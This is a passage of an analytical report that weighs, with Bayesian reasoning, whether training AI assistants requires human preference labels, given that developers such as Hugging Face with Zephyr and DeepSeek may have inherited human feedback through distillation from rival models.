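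The sources of hidden feedback are presumably a mixture of independent and shared ones. Each company's secret use of a rival's model is mostly independent of the others', while chatbot text on the web affects nearly all of them. If N starts at 0.5 and s is the probability that a shared source reached everyone, successes by developers that may have inherited human feedback can never lower N below s / (1 + s). Lowering N to 5% would first require being about 95% sure that no such source exists.

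Different inputs change the results but not their order. A prior of 0.8 for N falls to about 0.67 in the case of a single shared chance, and to below 0.003 if all three developers are clean. If labels are merely very useful, so that a clean developer succeeds with probability 0.3 under N instead of 0.05, three clean successes reduce the probability of N to 0.11.

The example also assumes that we hear about failures. Suppose 20 teams tried to train an assistant with no labels upstream, and only a team that succeeded would publish. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if N is true, and close to 100% if N is false. Learning only that somebody succeeded would reduce the probability of N from 0.5 to 0.39, instead of to 0.08. Nobody has a count of unpublished attempts, so even the clean cases should count for somewhat less.

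### Was the teacher needed?

The published debate about distillation is almost entirely about capabilities. Sun and colleagues come closest to publishing the argument about labels when they remark that models such as Alpaca indirectly inherit a dependence on human supervision. The objections from here on are therefore this report's own analysis, not positions that particular critics have taken.

A developer might use GPT-4 as a judge without needing it. GPT-4 was cheap and other researchers were already using it, so Hugging Face had little reason to look for an alternative. Perhaps a judge that didn't depend on human labels would have done nearly as well.

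That may be so, and it is why known inheritors leave N at 0.5 in the example instead of raising it. But Zephyr still isn't an example of success without human labels. Similarly, if a patient recovers after taking a drug, the drug may not have been necessary, but we can't cite the patient as someone who recovered without it.

Repeating Zephyr's training without OpenAI's models could settle the question for Zephyr. A base model from before ChatGPT would replace GPT-4 as the judge, and dialogues written by people would replace those from GPT-3.5. If people liked the result about as much as the original, OpenAI's models were convenient but not necessary. Other laboratories did something similar for reasoning when they tried to replicate DeepSeek's method, but nobody seems to have done it for Zephyr's preferences.

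The risks that developers took to get Claude's outputs are weak evidence of how much they needed its preferences. If Anthropic's accusations are accurate, several Chinese developers risked bans and sanctions for those outputs, so they presumably valued them highly. But a company will take risks for something that saves it six months, even if it could manage without it. Most of what they allegedly took was also reasoning and code rather than preferences.

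### When a developer copied only reasoning

A developer that copied only Claude's verified algebra would have inherited almost no human preferences, so it would be a mistake to discard its success as evidence because of the copying.

The calculation therefore depends on the chance that a developer inherited preferences, which can be much lower than the chance that it copied something. Suppose each of three developers has a separate 80% chance of having trained on a rival's outputs. If all such outputs carried preferences, N would fall only from 0.5 to 0.35. If only half of the developers that copied had copied outputs that carried preferences, each developer would have a 40% chance of having inherited them, and N would fall to 0.08. So the accusations against Chinese developers, even if all true, weaken the contingency inference less than one might expect from the number of exchanges with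 Claude.

This objection helps only if the rest of the developer's training was also free of human feedback. An assistant can't learn its tone, its caution or its sense of what is helpful from algebra. If these didn't come from Claude's reasoning, they came from the developer's own annotators, an AI judge, the base model's pretraining text or somewhere else, and any of those sources could carry human feedback too. Even R1-Zero started from a base model trained on many answers by OpenAI's models.

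### Labels that developers reuse

Another reply is that reuse makes labelling optional in the only sense that matters in practice. Once OpenAI's annotators had done their work, later developers could choose whether to repeat it or rely on it.

Human labels are optional for any single developer. But that doesn't mean all developers could have skipped labelling, because each may be able to skip it only if someone else does it. Similarly, people can read Homer without learning Greek only because translators learned it. People who say that human labels are optional should therefore say whether they mean for one company or for the whole industry. A government that wants to know whether annotation work will disappear needs the answer for the industry, which can't be inferred from Zephyr.

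The option may also be temporary. Annotators in 2022 compared short written answers. They didn't judge whether a coding agent should ask before deleting a file, or how often it should report back during an overnight task. If a base model's general knowledge isn't enough to answer such questions, someone has to supply new judgements, and developers who rely on inherited feedback have to wait for them. The need for new judgements could explain why leading laboratories still buy human labels, but so could habit or a wish to be slightly better than their competitors.

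If old labels generalise well to new tasks, however, a few large collections might serve the industry for a long time. A developer could test this by training one agent only on preferences inherited from older chatbots and another on fresh labels for the new tasks, then asking users which agent they prefer.

### Human writing as a substitute

Reviews, advice columns, marked essays and forum arguments all contain people's judgements about what is helpful, rude or dangerous. A base model trained on enough of this text may already have learned most of what annotators would teach it, and may need only a few instructions to apply it.

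This seems to be the best positive reason to think N is false. It would explain why Bai and colleagues' base models were such good judges and how Dromedary-2 could be trained with so few examples.

Developers who skip human labelling today provide little evidence that human labels are optional, because their base models were trained on chatbots' answers as well as human opinions. Using older base models avoids this problem, but so far the results have only reached the standard of a 2023 chatbot.

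If the explanation is right, it also limits what "optional" means. Developers could stop paying people to compare chatbot answers, but they would still depend on the enormous number of people who wrote down what they thought was good. Whether that counts as doing without human feedback depends partly on the definition, though it clearly does for anyone deciding how many annotators to hire.

We can still learn from comparing AI developers if we accept this criticism. No two of them are fully independent, because they share chip suppliers, published research and former employees, but they only need to be independent in the ingredient being tested. Two companies that use the same Nvidia chips can still be independent tests of whether assistants need human labels, because chips don't carry preferences. Shared connections matter here when they can pass human preferences to both companies' models,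 as a shared teacher model or shared web text can.

### Did the first developers have a choice?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it had hardly any other developers' models to draw on, so its decision to use labels is more informative than later developers' decisions. If labels are necessary somewhere upstream, someone had to collect them first, and OpenAI's annotators did work that no other company had done for it; otherwise, OpenAI could have built a comparable assistant without labels.

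The methods needed to train an assistant without human labels probably existed by the end of 2022, when Self-Instruct had taught GPT-3 to follow instructions and Anthropic had used a base model as a judge. But nobody combined them into an assistant as good as ChatGPT. The people who came closest had an advantage over OpenAI because, by 2023, they had seen ChatGPT and knew what they were aiming for, as Dromedary's borrowed phrases suggest.

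So human labelling may have been avoidable in principle, but not for the developers who had to decide at the time. OpenAI had a method that worked with about 40 contractors, and the alternatives were unproven. A company in that position would sensibly pay for labels even if it saw a fair chance of managing without them. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness, which also looks more like a practical choice than the result of a failed attempt to do without them.

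Galton's problem also applies to the developers who did collect labels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used them, but their choices may be closer to one decision than to three independent ones. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta developed Llama 2-Chat after OpenAI had published its method and ChatGPT had made it famous. The three companies' agreement is weak evidence that labels were necessary, for the same reason that the success of GPT-4's students is weak evidence that they were unnecessary.

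Better evidence that human labels were necessary would come from a developer that tried hard to do without them, failed, and then succeeded after buying them. DeepSeek's move from R1-Zero to R1 is the closest documented case, but its annotators rewrote and checked text instead of ranking answers. This shows that DeepSeek wanted human help with R1, but not that it needed human preference labels.
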